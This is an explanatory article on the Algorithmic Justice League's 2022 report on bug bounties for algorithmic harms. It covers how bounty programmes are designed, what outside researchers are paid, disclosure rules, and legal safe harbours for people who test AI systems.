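# The Algorithmic Justice League's 2022 report "Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?"

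## What is the report, and what practice does it borrow from security?

*Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* is a research report that the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) published in January 2022. AJL is a nonprofit that the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded to expose and fight the harms that algorithms cause. A bug bounty is a programme in which an organisation pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its systems, usually per accepted report. The practice comes from computer security, where hundreds of companies and public bodies use it, including Google, Starbucks and the US Department of Defense. The report's five authors, Josh Kenway, Camille François, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, asked whether bug bounties could also help find software that injures people or treats them unfairly.

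The Algorithmic Justice League's 2022 report "Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?" gives a qualified yes to the question in its title. Francois and Costanza-Chock presented the work that February in a talk whose title, *Neither Band-Aids nor Silver Bullets* (2022), sums up most of that answer. A bounty can bring an organisation reports it would not otherwise get, but somebody still has to check them and act on them. Bounties are therefore "just one tool", as AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022) puts it. The report adds that whoever runs such a programme has to pay the finders fairly and recruit community advocates as well as programmers.

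### How a security bug bounty works

Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, launched the first bug bounty in 1995, according to ZDNet's *The new weapon in the fight against biased algorithms*. In 2020, Google paid 662 researchers a total of $6.7 million.

An organisation starts by publishing a scope, which lists the sites, apps or devices that outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw that qualify. Rockstar Games, the publisher of Grand Theft Auto, rules out generic error messages, passwords already made public, and attacks that work only against the attacker's own account, among many other exclusions. The scope also serves as legal permission, which matters because probing a stranger's server can lead to a court case. Under GitHub's *Rules of Engagement*, researchers may test only in-scope sites that the code-hosting company itself operates. In return they get a safe harbour, a promise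 that protects good-faith researchers from legal action.

The researcher then looks for bugs, writes up any they find so that a stranger can reproduce them, and submits the report confidentially. In the next step, called triage, someone checks the incoming reports, ranks them and passes them to a person who can act on them. Few reports get through this step. Meta (2021) received around 25,000 reports in a year and paid bounties on just over 800, or about 3%.

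The size of the reward normally depends on how serious the flaw is, and the money goes to whoever reported it first, even if someone else did the same work. According to AJL's table of programme types, which Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) reproduced in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, organisations generally do not pay for reports of flaws they already know about.

The next step is repair, sometimes followed by publication. HackerOne, one of the largest bounty platforms (companies that run these programmes on behalf of others), tells researchers to report privately and to give the organisation enough time to publish a fix. But the organisation typically also has a right to keep the flaw secret. AI has lately shifted the strain towards repair, since easier discovery does little to help an organisation that was already slow to patch. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in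 the Age of AI*, shared an article by Melissa Hathaway, who argues that frontier models now find exploitable flaws on their own at unprecedented speed and scale.

### What each side got from Hack the Pentagon

Hack the Pentagon was the US federal government's first bug bounty, and AJL interviewed the people who ran it for its report. The pilot lasted from 18 April to 12 May 2016 and covered five public-facing military websites, according to the Department of Defense's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016). The department hired HackerOne to host it. The first report of a flaw arrived 13 minutes after the start. In all, 1,410 people signed up and sent in 1,189 reports, of which 138 described valid flaws that nobody had already reported.

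Earlier penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weak points, had missed all 138 flaws, and the department fixed every one, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. The contract cost $150,000, or less than $1,100 per flaw. The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit. The contract price presumably leaves out the wages of the staff who stood by to make repairs, but the gap is still wide. Ash Carter, then the defense secretary, also said in remarks released by the Department of Defense that because outsiders found the flaws, the department's own specialists could spend more of their time fixing them.

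HackerOne recruited the participants, weeded out duplicate and worthless reports, brought in a firm to do background checks and handled the payouts. It also acted as an intermediary between the hackers and the military, which reassured people who feared that the department was building a database of hackers. About half of the $150,000 went to bounties, and the rest paid for running the programme. HackerOne also got a renewed contract and a prestigious client to cite to other customers. The department later signed up two of its competitors, Synack and Bugcrowd, according to U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon*.

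The hackers got permission, some money and, for many, the satisfaction of helping their country. HackerOne's *What Was It Like To Hack the Pentagon?* puts the average bounty at $588 and the largest at $3,500, for a flaw that let an attacker insert commands into a site's database. The top earner made $15,000, about a fifth of the roughly $75,000 in rewards. Of the 250 people who submitted at least one report, 58 were paid. The other 192 worked for free, as did anyone who searched and found nothing. *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* is referring to this kind of arrangement when it warns that outside researchers' pay can be nonexistent, uncertain or incomplete.

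The pilot also ran under favorable conditions. Everyone involved agreed on what a security hole was. The owner of the websites wanted the holes closed and had a team ready to close them in near real time. The department noted that it had tried the idea only on public-facing websites.

### Why algorithmic harm is a harder target

An algorithmic harm is an injury or unfair treatment that people suffer because of how an automated system works or is used. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) gives examples on its project page. A school fires a teacher after an automated assessment tool gives them a low rating. Police arrest a Black man at his own home after a system wrongly matches his face to security camera footage. AJL asks how either of them would report what happened, and how they would know or prove that a biased algorithm was to blame.

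A researcher working alone on a laptop can demonstrate a database flaw like the one that earned $3,500, and the website's owner can repeat the demonstration a minute later. The teacher, by contrast, has seen only one score. To show that the tool is biased, they would need other teachers' scores, some facts about those teachers and probably access to the tool. The tool may also be doing exactly what its designers intended. In that case there is no bug in the ordinary sense, and the problem is that someone based a decision on that score when they should not have.

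Raji told ZDNet in March 2021, while the research was under way, that harm depends on the person who suffers it, who may see it very differently from the company that built the system. Even with an agreed definition and a ranking of harms, the field would still lack a method for detecting bias. Companies may also have little incentive to fix it, because the people a biased system hurts are often not its paying customers, and the remedy may be to redesign the product or withdraw it, which costs far more than a patch. Raji had already audited Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, and found gender and racial bias in it. She said Amazon's people were "incredibly hostile and defensive", and she expected companies to cooperate only under regulation or extreme public pressure.

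François sounded more hopeful a year later, by which time Twitter had held a public contest to find bias in one of its tools. In *A strategy to minimize bias in A.I. that any company can use*, McGirt and Vanian (2022) asked her about companies that feared a backlash if they did the same. "Twitter did it, Twitter's fine," she said. She and Raji can both be right, because Raji's objection is that companies have no particular reason to hold a bias bounty, which may be true even if holding one wouldn't harm them.

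### How AJL came to write the report

The idea of applying security models such as bug bounties to algorithmic harms dates from a stay at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy, where Buolamwini met François. In the foundation's *A Call for Centering Focus on People Harmed By AI*, François recalls that the idea "emerged naturally" while the two were comparing their work in the library. The foundation funded what AJL then called the Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty, a platform on which individuals, companies and others could identify and address such harms.

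By March 2021 the project had a wider scope and a new name, Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms, or CRASH. The Algorithmic Justice League's project page lists bounties alongside audits, education and coordinated bias disclosure, in which the finder and the company would agree when and how to publish a problem. The team also wanted to route each report to someone who could help the person who made it, perhaps a lawyer, a journalist or a community organiser. A security bounty has no such step, because the company that receives the report is also the party with the problem.

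Kenway was the project's bug bounty research fellow. François came from security and the study of disinformation. She had been chief innovation officer at Graphika, a company that investigates online influence campaigns, and before that a researcher at Google. Costanza-Chock is a design scholar whose book *Design Justice* opens with an airport body scanner. Its operator must press a blue "boy" button or a pink "girl" button before each scan, and the machine then flags many trans people as risky. This can happen even if the scanner's code has no errors, so it is a good test of what a bounty would count as a bug.

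Buolamwini and Raji had done this kind of testing themselves. In 2018 and 2019 Buolamwini completed two studies of commercial face analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and others, which were less accurate on darker-skinned women's faces than on white men's. Some of the software misclassified Black women 35% of the time and white men 1%. By June 2020 IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had all said that they would stop or pause sales of facial recognition to the police. So two of the report's five authors already had experience of bringing such findings to companies without a bounty programme to submit them to.

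The team reviewed the literature, studied past and present disclosure programmes, and interviewed practitioners, including HackerOne's chief executive and chief technology officer and the organisers of Hack the Pentagon. According to AIhub, they wanted to know how bounties might build a community of researchers, develop the field's methods and make the industry more accountable. The team produced a list of design levers, which are the choices that distinguish one programme from another, and a case study of Twitter's contest.

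A study like this can explain well how programmes work from the inside and which trade-offs their managers worry about, but it cannot show that bounties reduce algorithmic harm. That would take a record of programmes and their results, which barely existed in January 2022. The interviewees included HackerOne executives, who know more about triage than almost anyone but also sell bounties, so their views on whether bounties are worth having should be treated with caution. The authors seem to have done this, since they go on to criticise the platforms for favouring the organisations that pay them. *Bounty Everything*, a study by Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens for the research institute Data & Society, relies more on hackers' own accounts and draws on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts. Both reports were launched at the same online event, Columbia University's *Debugging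 Bug Bounties* (2022).

### Bounties beyond security before 2022

The report was also responding to companies that had already begun paying people to report misuse of data. Facebook was first, in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data through an app. *Data Abuse Bounty* (Greene, 2018) offered rewards to people with first-hand knowledge and proof that an app on Facebook's platform was passing on people's data to be sold, stolen, or used for scams or political influence. There was no maximum reward, and Greene mentioned that ordinary bug reports had earned as much as $40,000. Google (2019) followed with a similar programme for Android apps and Chrome extensions, run with HackerOne, and paid up to $50,000.

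These two programmes paid people the way a bug bounty does, but the reports they paid for were closer to whistleblowing. The reports were always about someone else's misconduct, never the company's own. Facebook responded by shutting down the offending app, and Google responded by removing the app from its store.

Rockstar's offer was closer to a bounty for algorithmic harm. The company promised $10,000 to anyone who could show that its anti-cheating system had wrongly banned a player from Grand Theft Auto Online. RockstarINTEL, a news site about the company's games, reported Rockstar's claim that it had found no evidence of a mistaken ban in six years. The company also said that every banned player who appealed had lost because the evidence showed they had cheated in some way. But Rockstar judged that evidence itself, and a wrongly banned player would find it hard to prove from outside the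 company that they had not cheated. A shortage of successful claims would therefore be weak evidence that the system rarely bans players by mistake.

Corellium (AJL's page spells it "Correlium") sells software that imitates an iPhone for testing. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would scan photos for child sexual abuse material as users uploaded them to iCloud, and it made promises about privacy and security. Corellium offered to fund independent checks of such promises. It reasoned, 9to5Mac (2021) reported, that an error in any one component could subvert the whole system. AppleInsider reported that Corellium would choose up to three research proposals and give each $5,000 and a year's free use of its software. This was not really a bounty, because the money did not depend on finding anything and came from a third party rather than the company whose claims were being tested.

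The authors found no plan behind these experiments and no settled best practice. The idea of paying for reports of bias in AI was only a few years old, and Kucenko and colleagues trace it to two articles from 2018. Of the programmes on AJL's list, only Twitter's 2021 contest, on the tool that cropped users' photos, asked outsiders to show that a company's own algorithm treated some groups worse than others.

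## How does the report propose to structure the work?

The report's main practical proposal is its table of design levers. These levers come from computer security, so their usefulness depends on how closely algorithmic harms resemble security holes.

### Why the security model needs changing

Some algorithmic harms closely resemble a software bug. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas", that single example was enough to show that the app needed fixing. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) calls this instance-based auditing and contrasts it with comparison-based auditing, where only a pattern across many cases proves the harm. The researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw an advert linking it to an arrest record. That could have been chance, so she searched for many Black-sounding names and compared the results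 with those for other names. A programme that pays for one reproducible flaw suits the Google Photos case much better than Sweeney's.

People can also disagree about whether there is a harm. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop on bias bounties where one team discussed clothing sites that ask for a customer's gender. Some queer people find it affirming to state theirs, but the question may also reinforce the idea that clothes have a gender. Reproducing the site's output wouldn't settle whether the question is harmful. Developers also may not know where to look for harms. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent months reducing gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software, then learned after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

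Algorithmic harms are also harder to fix than security bugs. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) recommended that AI developers try bias and safety bounties, but warned that the analogy with security is imperfect. It suggested that a developer might in some cases pay for a report of a problem it can't yet fix, because users benefit from an accurate account of a system's limits.

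The report also leaves six practical questions for anyone setting up such a programme. How much should it pay for problems of different scale and severity? How will it solicit and judge submissions? How will it publish findings promptly? What will the reporting form look like in a product people already use? Who will handle the reports and fix the problems? How will it avoid perverse incentives, such as drawing talented people into badly specified work?

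AJL's levers cover some of these questions, namely the form of payment, who handles reports and when findings become public. They include no severity scale or reporting form, and repair appears only as one task of programme management.

### The levers and what each choice costs

A voluntary programme accepts reports only about organisations that have agreed to receive them, while an adversarial one also accepts reports about those that have not. This choice, listed in the table as "target entities", may be the most important one. Voluntary programmes give researchers permission to test and someone to write to, but they leave out every company that refuses, probably including some of the worst. Adversarial researchers can test organisations without their agreement, as Buolamwini and Raji did with commercial face analysis. However, they can expect no money or inside access from the target,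 and it may threaten to sue.

The report describes four ways to compensate researchers: non-monetary benefits alone, a bounty for each finding, a temporary contract that pays whatever they find, or a salaried job. Bounties are cheap for the organisation because it pays nothing to people who find nothing. They are a bad deal for researchers studying harms that can only be shown by comparing groups, who might collect data for a month, find no difference and earn nothing. Bounty programmes also usually refuse to pay for a flaw that someone has already reported. That rule suits a security hole in a database, since the owner learns nothing new from a second report, but a tenth report that a camera fails on Black faces is evidence of a pattern. Contracts and jobs avoid both problems, but they require the organisation to choose its researchers in advance, which excludes the strangers who make bounties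 useful.

The disclosure lever determines who else learns of a finding. Under delayed full disclosure, researchers may publish after a fixed period without further approval. Under coordinated disclosure they need the organisation's agreement, and under non-disclosure they can't publish at all. In security, a delay protects the public because criminals could exploit an unpatched flaw. There is less reason to wait when a hiring tool is already rejecting qualified women, since the applicants could challenge its decisions as soon as they knew.

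Participation can be public or by invitation. A public programme is more likely to reach the people a system harms, but it also brings in more weak reports to review. An invitation-only programme lets an organisation vet researchers before showing them anything confidential. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) suggests that AI labs could do both, by holding open contests with a panel of judges and privately inviting trusted bug hunters to test their internal systems.

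An organisation can have a bounty platform manage the programme, buy only some services from one, or do everything itself, including triage and checking that fixes work. Platforms have a lot of experience, mostly with security bugs, and the organisations pay them. Hiring a platform doesn't remove the work, and *The platformization of cybersecurity* (Plantin and Hurel, 2025) studies the coordination and adjustment that the platform model itself creates. In all three options, the target organisation or a company it hires runs the programme. The table has no option for the people a system affects to run the programme themselves.

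A programme can be ongoing, taking reports as products change, or time-limited, covering named products for a set period. A time-limited programme is easier to staff and budget for, but a harm may appear after it closes. For example, Google announced in 2020 that it had fixed its translation software's tendency to assign stereotyped genders to professions, but according to Shen and colleagues, the problem came back in other languages in 2021.

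The last row of the table has two sliding scales, scope and access. Scope runs from a few kinds of flaw or system to all of them. A wide scope lets people report harms that nobody predicted, but the judges then have no agreed way to rank them. Access runs from "closed box", where researchers use only what is publicly available, to "open box", where the organisation also provides material such as source code or documentation. Open-box access allows deeper testing, but Kucenko and colleagues note that a company might demand a non-disclosure agreement to protect its intellectual property and data, which could limit what researchers can publish.

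Software can judge submissions if the scope is narrow enough. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a programme in which each participant identifies a group that a model serves badly and submits a better model for that group. Software checks the claim on data held back for the purpose and, if the claim is correct, builds the improvement into the original model. The reward can depend on the size of the group and of the improvement, so no panel has to judge severity. This method can't correct a harm that comes from unrepresentative data, though it may show where the organisation needs to collect more. Paying by group size also discourages people from looking for harms to small minorities.

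### An illustration: the face-recognition door lock

The Algorithmic Justice League's project page gives the example of a tenant who can't get into their home because a face recognition system works badly for Black people. The details and numbers that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose that a landlord installs such locks in a large building. They wrongly refuse 1% of attempts by white tenants and 6% of attempts by Black tenants, at random. Each tenant uses the door 20 times a week. In any week, 18% of the white tenants will have at least one refusal and 29% of the Black tenants will have none, so a single tenant can't tell whether the lock is biased. But if 50 tenants from each group keep a log for a week, the Black tenants should record about 60 refusals and the white tenants about 10, a difference that is very hard to explain by chance.

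The company that sold the locks and the tenants would probably design different programmes.

| Lever | Vendor's version | Tenants' version |
|---|---|---|
| Target entities | Voluntary, covering the vendor's own locks | Adversarial, with or without the vendor's consent |
| Compensation | A bounty for the first report of each flaw | Hourly pay for keeping and analysing logs |
| Disclosure | Non-disclosure | Full disclosure after 60 days |
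| Participation | Invited security researchers | Any resident, anonymously if they wish |
| Management | A bounty platform | The tenants' association |
| Duration | Two weeks | As long as the locks are in use |
| Scope | Ways to fool the lock | Any harm from the lock or its records |
| Access | Closed box, with a demonstration lock | Closed box, unless the vendor shares its data |

The vendor's researchers might discover that a printed photograph opens the door. The vendor would fix this and publish nothing. It would not learn about the difference between Black and white tenants, because its programme covered only ways to fool the lock and included no tenants.

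The tenants would find that difference. They might also hear from a carer nobody had enrolled in the system, or learn that the landlord was using the entry records to check for overnight guests. They would publish the refusal counts and an anonymized account of these incidents. They might well ask for ordinary keys instead of a more accurate lock.

The tenants' version has weaknesses too. Residents with a grievance are more likely to keep logs, so the vendor could dispute the figures. Without access to the software, the tenants couldn't say why the lock fails. They would probably miss the photograph trick, and if they found it, they would want it fixed before anyone published it. They would also need money for the hourly pay. A joint programme, with the tenants' scope and the vendor's entry records, would find more than either version alone, but the vendor has little reason to agree to one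 unless the landlord or a regulator insists.

### What happens after a report arrives

Whichever version they choose, the Algorithmic Justice League argues, organisations need "digestive systems", meaning the staff and procedures to rank, assess and act on reports. Its model is the secure development lifecycle, in which a company does security work at every stage of making and maintaining software. For the lock, an equivalent would include testing it on a wide range of faces before sale, monitoring refusals after installation and giving somebody the authority to replace it.

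Others have given similar advice. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) warns that developers remain responsible for finding and fixing problems even if they offer bounties, and should also put more resources into doing so before release. Andrew Cormack of Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, told Tech Monitor that companies should complete internal and third-party checks before opening a bounty. Running a bounty is also expensive. Rethink Priorities estimated that a well-resourced trial of an AI safety bounty could cost up to $500,000, more than three times the price of the Hack the Pentagon contract, and take four months of staff time.

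Even the reporting form involves a trade-off. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Developers need to know which version of a model the person used, where the person was and whether they reached the model through a website or another product. Most systems asked only for the model's name or left such details to an open-ended box. Anonymity would matter to a tenant who feared their landlord, but only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

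Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form with six required fields and follow-up questions that depend on the answers. It can also send one report to several developers and databases. This should make triage easier, but recipients still need a reason to act on the reports.

The life-cycle argument is sound advice for a company that wants to fix its products. But if hiring the staff is a condition for opening a programme, a company can avoid inviting reports by never hiring the staff. The argument matters most when reports go only to the company. If the tenants publish their logs, a lawyer, a journalist or a housing regulator can use them even if nobody at the vendor reads them.

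### Who takes part, and who is in charge

Security platforms give their hackers teaching materials and tools, and encourage them to develop and share more. The Algorithmic Justice League wants similar resources for people who investigate algorithmic harms. It also wants to include community advocates and people from outside computer science, and it warns against "unduly elevating technical skills".

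Much of the work doesn't require coding. Shen and colleagues suggest four roles for people auditing a system together. Initiators spot a problem, generalisers work out how far it extends and what might cause it, amplifiers publicise it, and synthesisers summarise the findings so others can build on them. In the cases they studied, which included user investigations of Twitter, Yelp and Booking.com, people struggled to keep track of one another's findings. Shen and colleagues also propose software to help people without statistical training make comparisons like Sweeney's. They add that badly designed rewards could weaken people's existing motives, so the fair pay AJL demands would need careful design.

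Dennler and colleagues, members of a group of queer researchers called Queer in AI, asked whether inviting people to take part is enough. They held a workshop at a 2022 conference on fairness in computing. Some of the organisers had entered Twitter's contest and found that its scoring missed common harms to queer people, so they hoped for a better scoring scheme. Nine teams of about three to five people met in two three-hour sessions, one online and one in person. Each team had a facilitator and kept a record. The online teams revised an existing scheme for scoring harms, while the in-person teams started from an AI system, listed the harms it might do to queer people and worked towards a scheme of their own. Participants also questioned who should own a bounty and whether it would work.

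The organisers sorted the discussions into four themes:

- **Queer harms** came up in all nine teams, and some of them came from bounties themselves. Reporting a harm can out the person who reports it, and looking for abusive output means having to see it.
- **Control** came up in five teams. Companies decide what counts as fair, and a bounty leaves little room to argue that nobody should use an algorithm for hiring in the first place.
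- **Accountability** came up in three teams. One pointed out that audits cost money and that a company may face legal risks if it uncovers harm.
- **Limitations of bias bounties** also came up in three teams, which mentioned the technical knowledge that bounties demand and their failure to address the causes of harm.

Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot be effective unless the communities that a system harms own them. A public competition with prizes could remain, but the community would decide whether a bounty suited the system. Workshop participants also wanted a say in how to judge reports and distribute the money. The organisers argue that community ownership would align auditors' incentives with the needs of the people harmed, increase trust and give small groups attention that they might not get in a broader audit.

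This is a strong argument about who should set the scope, since the vendor of the lock is unlikely to have asked about overnight guests. But "cannot be effective" goes too far, because a vendor's own contest could still find and fix a difference in accuracy that matters to tenants. Dennler and colleagues accept that bounties can uncover harms developers did not foresee. Only two of the nine teams discussed ownership and incentives, and everyone at the workshop was attending a technical conference. Tenants or teachers without a technical background might want something different.

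Community ownership also needs money. Grants may come with the funder's own aims, so Dennler and colleagues propose treating the work as mutual aid, which people would keep up because it helps their community directly. Mutual aid could easily become the unpaid labour that AJL warns about.

Companies may also refuse to take part. Kucenko and colleagues, one of whom helped organise the workshop, consider the objection that companies would see co-design, in which affected people help to design the programme, as an extra burden when so few run bias bounties at all. François's point that Twitter came to no harm addresses the fear of bad publicity, but not the worry about extra work. Kucenko and colleagues reply that case studies of co-design could show how to reconcile the two sides, which would make bounties easier to adopt. This is plausible, but so far only a proposal for research. They also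 warn that if bounties are made too comfortable for companies, companies might tighten the entry rules to avoid weak reports and so exclude people who can't code.

The objection matters more if the programme needs the vendor's consent. The tenants can log refusals at their own front doors without asking the vendor. To get its software or entry records, they will have to offer terms it can accept or find a regulator who can compel it to hand them over.

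## Why does the report warn about outside researchers' labour?

In the door-lock example, the tenants' association needed money to pay residents for keeping logs. A company that opens a bounty can get similar work from outsiders while paying for only a small part of it. The Algorithmic Justice League therefore describes many schemes for finding flaws as a form of outsourcing, with pay "ranging from nothing to uncertain to incomplete". Even a researcher who wins a bounty may not be paid for all the hours they put in.

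AJL also worries about the bug bounty platforms. A few companies, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, dominate the business, so researchers who dislike their terms have few alternatives. The platforms' customers are the target organisations, and AJL argues that this biases the platforms towards them, for example when deciding whether a researcher may publish a report. It adds that the platforms' contributors lack diversity. This is a bigger problem when searching for algorithmic harms than for security flaws, because the people who know what to look for are often those a system has harmed.

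These problems can occur separately. Google runs its own bounty programmes without a platform, and researchers there can still work for weeks and earn nothing. A platform could also pay researchers generously but keep every finding secret. Raising the rewards would therefore address only part of AJL's complaint.

### What a chance of a reward is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher spends a 40-hour week testing a hiring tool and has a 20% chance of earning a $1,000 bounty. The work pays an average of 0.2 × $1,000 = $200, or $5 an hour. In most weeks the researcher earns nothing, and there is an 11% chance that they will have earned nothing after ten weeks.

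A contract at $50 an hour would pay $2,000 for the same week, whatever the researcher found. The bounty would have to be $10,000 to match that on average. A salaried employee at the same rate would also earn money while learning a new tool or waiting for a reply, and usually during holidays.

If five people each spend a week on the hiring tool, the company gets 200 hours of work and expects to pay out $1,000, while five contracts would cost it $10,000. Some of that work may be useful even if it finds no bias, since it is worth knowing that a careful test found no difference in the tool's results for men and women.

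Real programmes can be this lopsided. The security company Sophos offers rewards of up to $80,000. In 2025 it paid $59,400 for just over 50 reports, and about 420 researchers took part, according to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. That averages more than $1,100 per report but only $141 per participant, or about $5 an hour for 28 hours' work. Even if every paid report came from a different person, roughly seven in eight participants earned nothing.

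Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's bounty programme and later worked for HackerOne, has long called the industry's labour practices exploitative. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs* puts most bounties closer to $200 than $2,000. In that article, she argued that companies should hire and keep people to do this work. She expects ever larger prizes to make that harder, because they will give the best researchers less reason to take a job. She also advised the Pentagon not to offer cash rewards until it could trace, patch and retest flaws itself.

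### What bounty hunters say about the work

Ellis and Stevens's interview study, *Bounty Everything*, reached a similar view of the labour. According to Data & Society's summary, bounty hunters do piecework, and payment conditions vary greatly between companies. Programmes are willing to take on a diverse workforce but deny it the job security and access that in-house security staff have. Interviews can show how this arrangement hurts people, but they can't establish how many are affected.

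For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list what affected their work, reduced the answers to 54 factors, had 159 hunters rate those factors, and interviewed 24 people. Of the 115 people in the larger survey who gave their yearly income from bounties, 33 earned less than $1,000, another 57 earned less than $30,000, and 12 earned at least $75,000. Most respondents hunted for fewer than 20 hours a week, so a low yearly income does not always mean a low hourly rate. On the other hand, the researchers recruited mainly among people credited with a published bug and probably missed those who had tried and failed to get started.

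The bug hunters' worst problem was slow replies or none, followed by disappointing responses, such as a manager downgrading a bug and cutting the reward. Both ranked above duplicate reports and the stress of irregular income. Companies could fix much of this by hiring more staff to answer reports, without giving up bounties. But five interviewees thought companies might trick hunters to avoid paying them, for instance by fixing a bug, lowering its severity and then going silent.

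The interviews give only limited support to AJL's claim that platforms are biased. A platform can mediate when a hunter and a company disagree. Eight interviewees had a poor opinion of this mediation and five a good one, and four said platforms favour the companies that pay them. Nobody in the study compared the platforms' actual decisions. Platforms generally can't overrule a company's final assessment, so even a neutral mediator might not get a hunter paid.

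The study also found benefits. Akgul and colleagues scored each factor so that the chance of a hunter rating one factor above another is the first factor's score divided by the sum of both scores. Money scored 0.191 and learning 0.170, so a hunter would rate money above learning only about 53% of the time. Enjoyment came next, then legal permission to hack, then flexible hours and location. A third of the 159 hunters had no education beyond secondary school, which suggests that bounties are open to people whom a conventional employer might reject. But two interviewees warned that the low barrier to entry is deceptive, because they had taken years to build the necessary skills.

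Some of these benefits may not apply to people who look for algorithmic harms. A young hacker who spends a month on a failed search has at least practised skills they can use on the next website. But a teacher who has spent that time documenting an unfair assessment tool probably doesn't want a career in auditing software, so the pay and the chance of a remedy matter more to them.

The larger survey included 147 men and two women. Respondents were more diverse geographically, with 64 living in South Asia and 22 in North America. The platforms reach people far from Silicon Valley, but a group that is almost entirely male is likely to miss some harms to women.

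### Why managers like the system better

Between March 2022 and March 2023, Plantin and Hurel interviewed 13 people who had managed bounty programmes at ten companies. The managers described a lot of work that the platforms leave to them. They have to attract good hackers, deal with worthless reports, find out who inside the company owns the faulty system, persuade that person to fix it, and negotiate with the hacker over when to publish.

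Most of the managers enjoyed dealing with hackers and did not want the platforms to impose more rules. They liked being able to pay extra for a clear report, reward an interesting bug outside the official scope, or invite a productive hacker into a private programme, where pay is typically better. But this freedom also makes hackers' income hard to predict. A manager who can raise a reward at will can usually lower it too, and the hacker has no contract to rely on.

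The managers also tend to favour people who are already successful. Earlier research that Plantin and Hurel cite found that a few researchers report often and earn well, while the vast majority report little and earn little or nothing. Inviting the best performers into private programmes presumably widens that gap. Someone with one serious harm to report but no record on a platform starts with the lowest standing.

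### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the top rewards in its main bounty programme by about 200%, after leaving them largely unchanged since 2013. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used Google's internal records to study what changed after the increase. All six authors were affiliated with Google. Their data covered 957 distinct bugs that 487 researchers reported in 2023 and 2024, and they also examined two Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same.

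After Google raised its rewards, it received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of roughly 37%. Wang and colleagues did not find definitive evidence that the higher rewards caused this overall rise, but they found clear evidence that the extra money brought in more of the most valuable bugs. Some of these came from experienced researchers who turned to more valuable targets, and the rest came from a small number of highly productive newcomers. The total number of newcomers did not rise.

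Better pay buys better work, which is a good argument for AJL's demand that companies pay properly. But the study counted bugs rather than hours, so it can't show whether the typical researcher's hourly pay improved. If a company triples a prize, the winners get three times as much, but everyone else still gets nothing. Wang and colleagues note that luck and differences in skill weaken the link between effort and pay.

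### Who decides what becomes public

According to AIhub's summary, AJL wants programmes to "guarantee some form of public disclosure" instead of letting target organisations keep reports secret. Such a guarantee could allow a delay, or a summary that omits private details, but it would prevent the company from keeping a finding secret permanently.

Secrecy hurts researchers as well as the people a system harms. Of the 24 hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 18 said they learned from other people's published reports, and ten used such reports to judge how a programme treats people. Yet when choosing a programme, hunters cared much less about whether it allowed publication than about its scope or rewards. A hunter can accept secrecy in one programme and still use reports published elsewhere. Competition for researchers is thus unlikely to make companies more open, which strengthens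 the case for a guarantee.

Some companies would probably refuse to open a bounty on those terms. Others already negotiate publication, as Plantin and Hurel's managers did, although the researcher must then bargain with the people who set the reward. Anthropic's disclosure policy has elements of both. It supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it also tells them not to reveal a flaw without "notice" from the company, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. A fixed deadline would give researchers more certainty.

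### Where safe harbours for AI research stand

Finally, AJL demands protection for people who test systems without the owner's consent. Fear of legal trouble is common even among people who work on bounties. Sixteen of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed called programmes without a safe harbour risky, and eight recalled legal action against hunters.

The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, for example, isn't looking for a security hole. The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account.

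Losing an account can end a project, because researchers often can't study a commercial AI model without one. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of the policies of seven leading generative AI developers. None offered comprehensive protection for outside research, and companies often blocked it through their terms of service or suspended people who reported flaws. Many developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

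A month after the Stanford brief, Longpre and Appel (2025) presented proposals from a group of 34 authors in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The proposals included legal language that developers could copy into their policies, bounties for AI flaws, and a centre that would pass each report to every company it concerned. Longpre and Appel warned that many researchers were not reporting flaws, or were telling only one developer about flaws that affected several.

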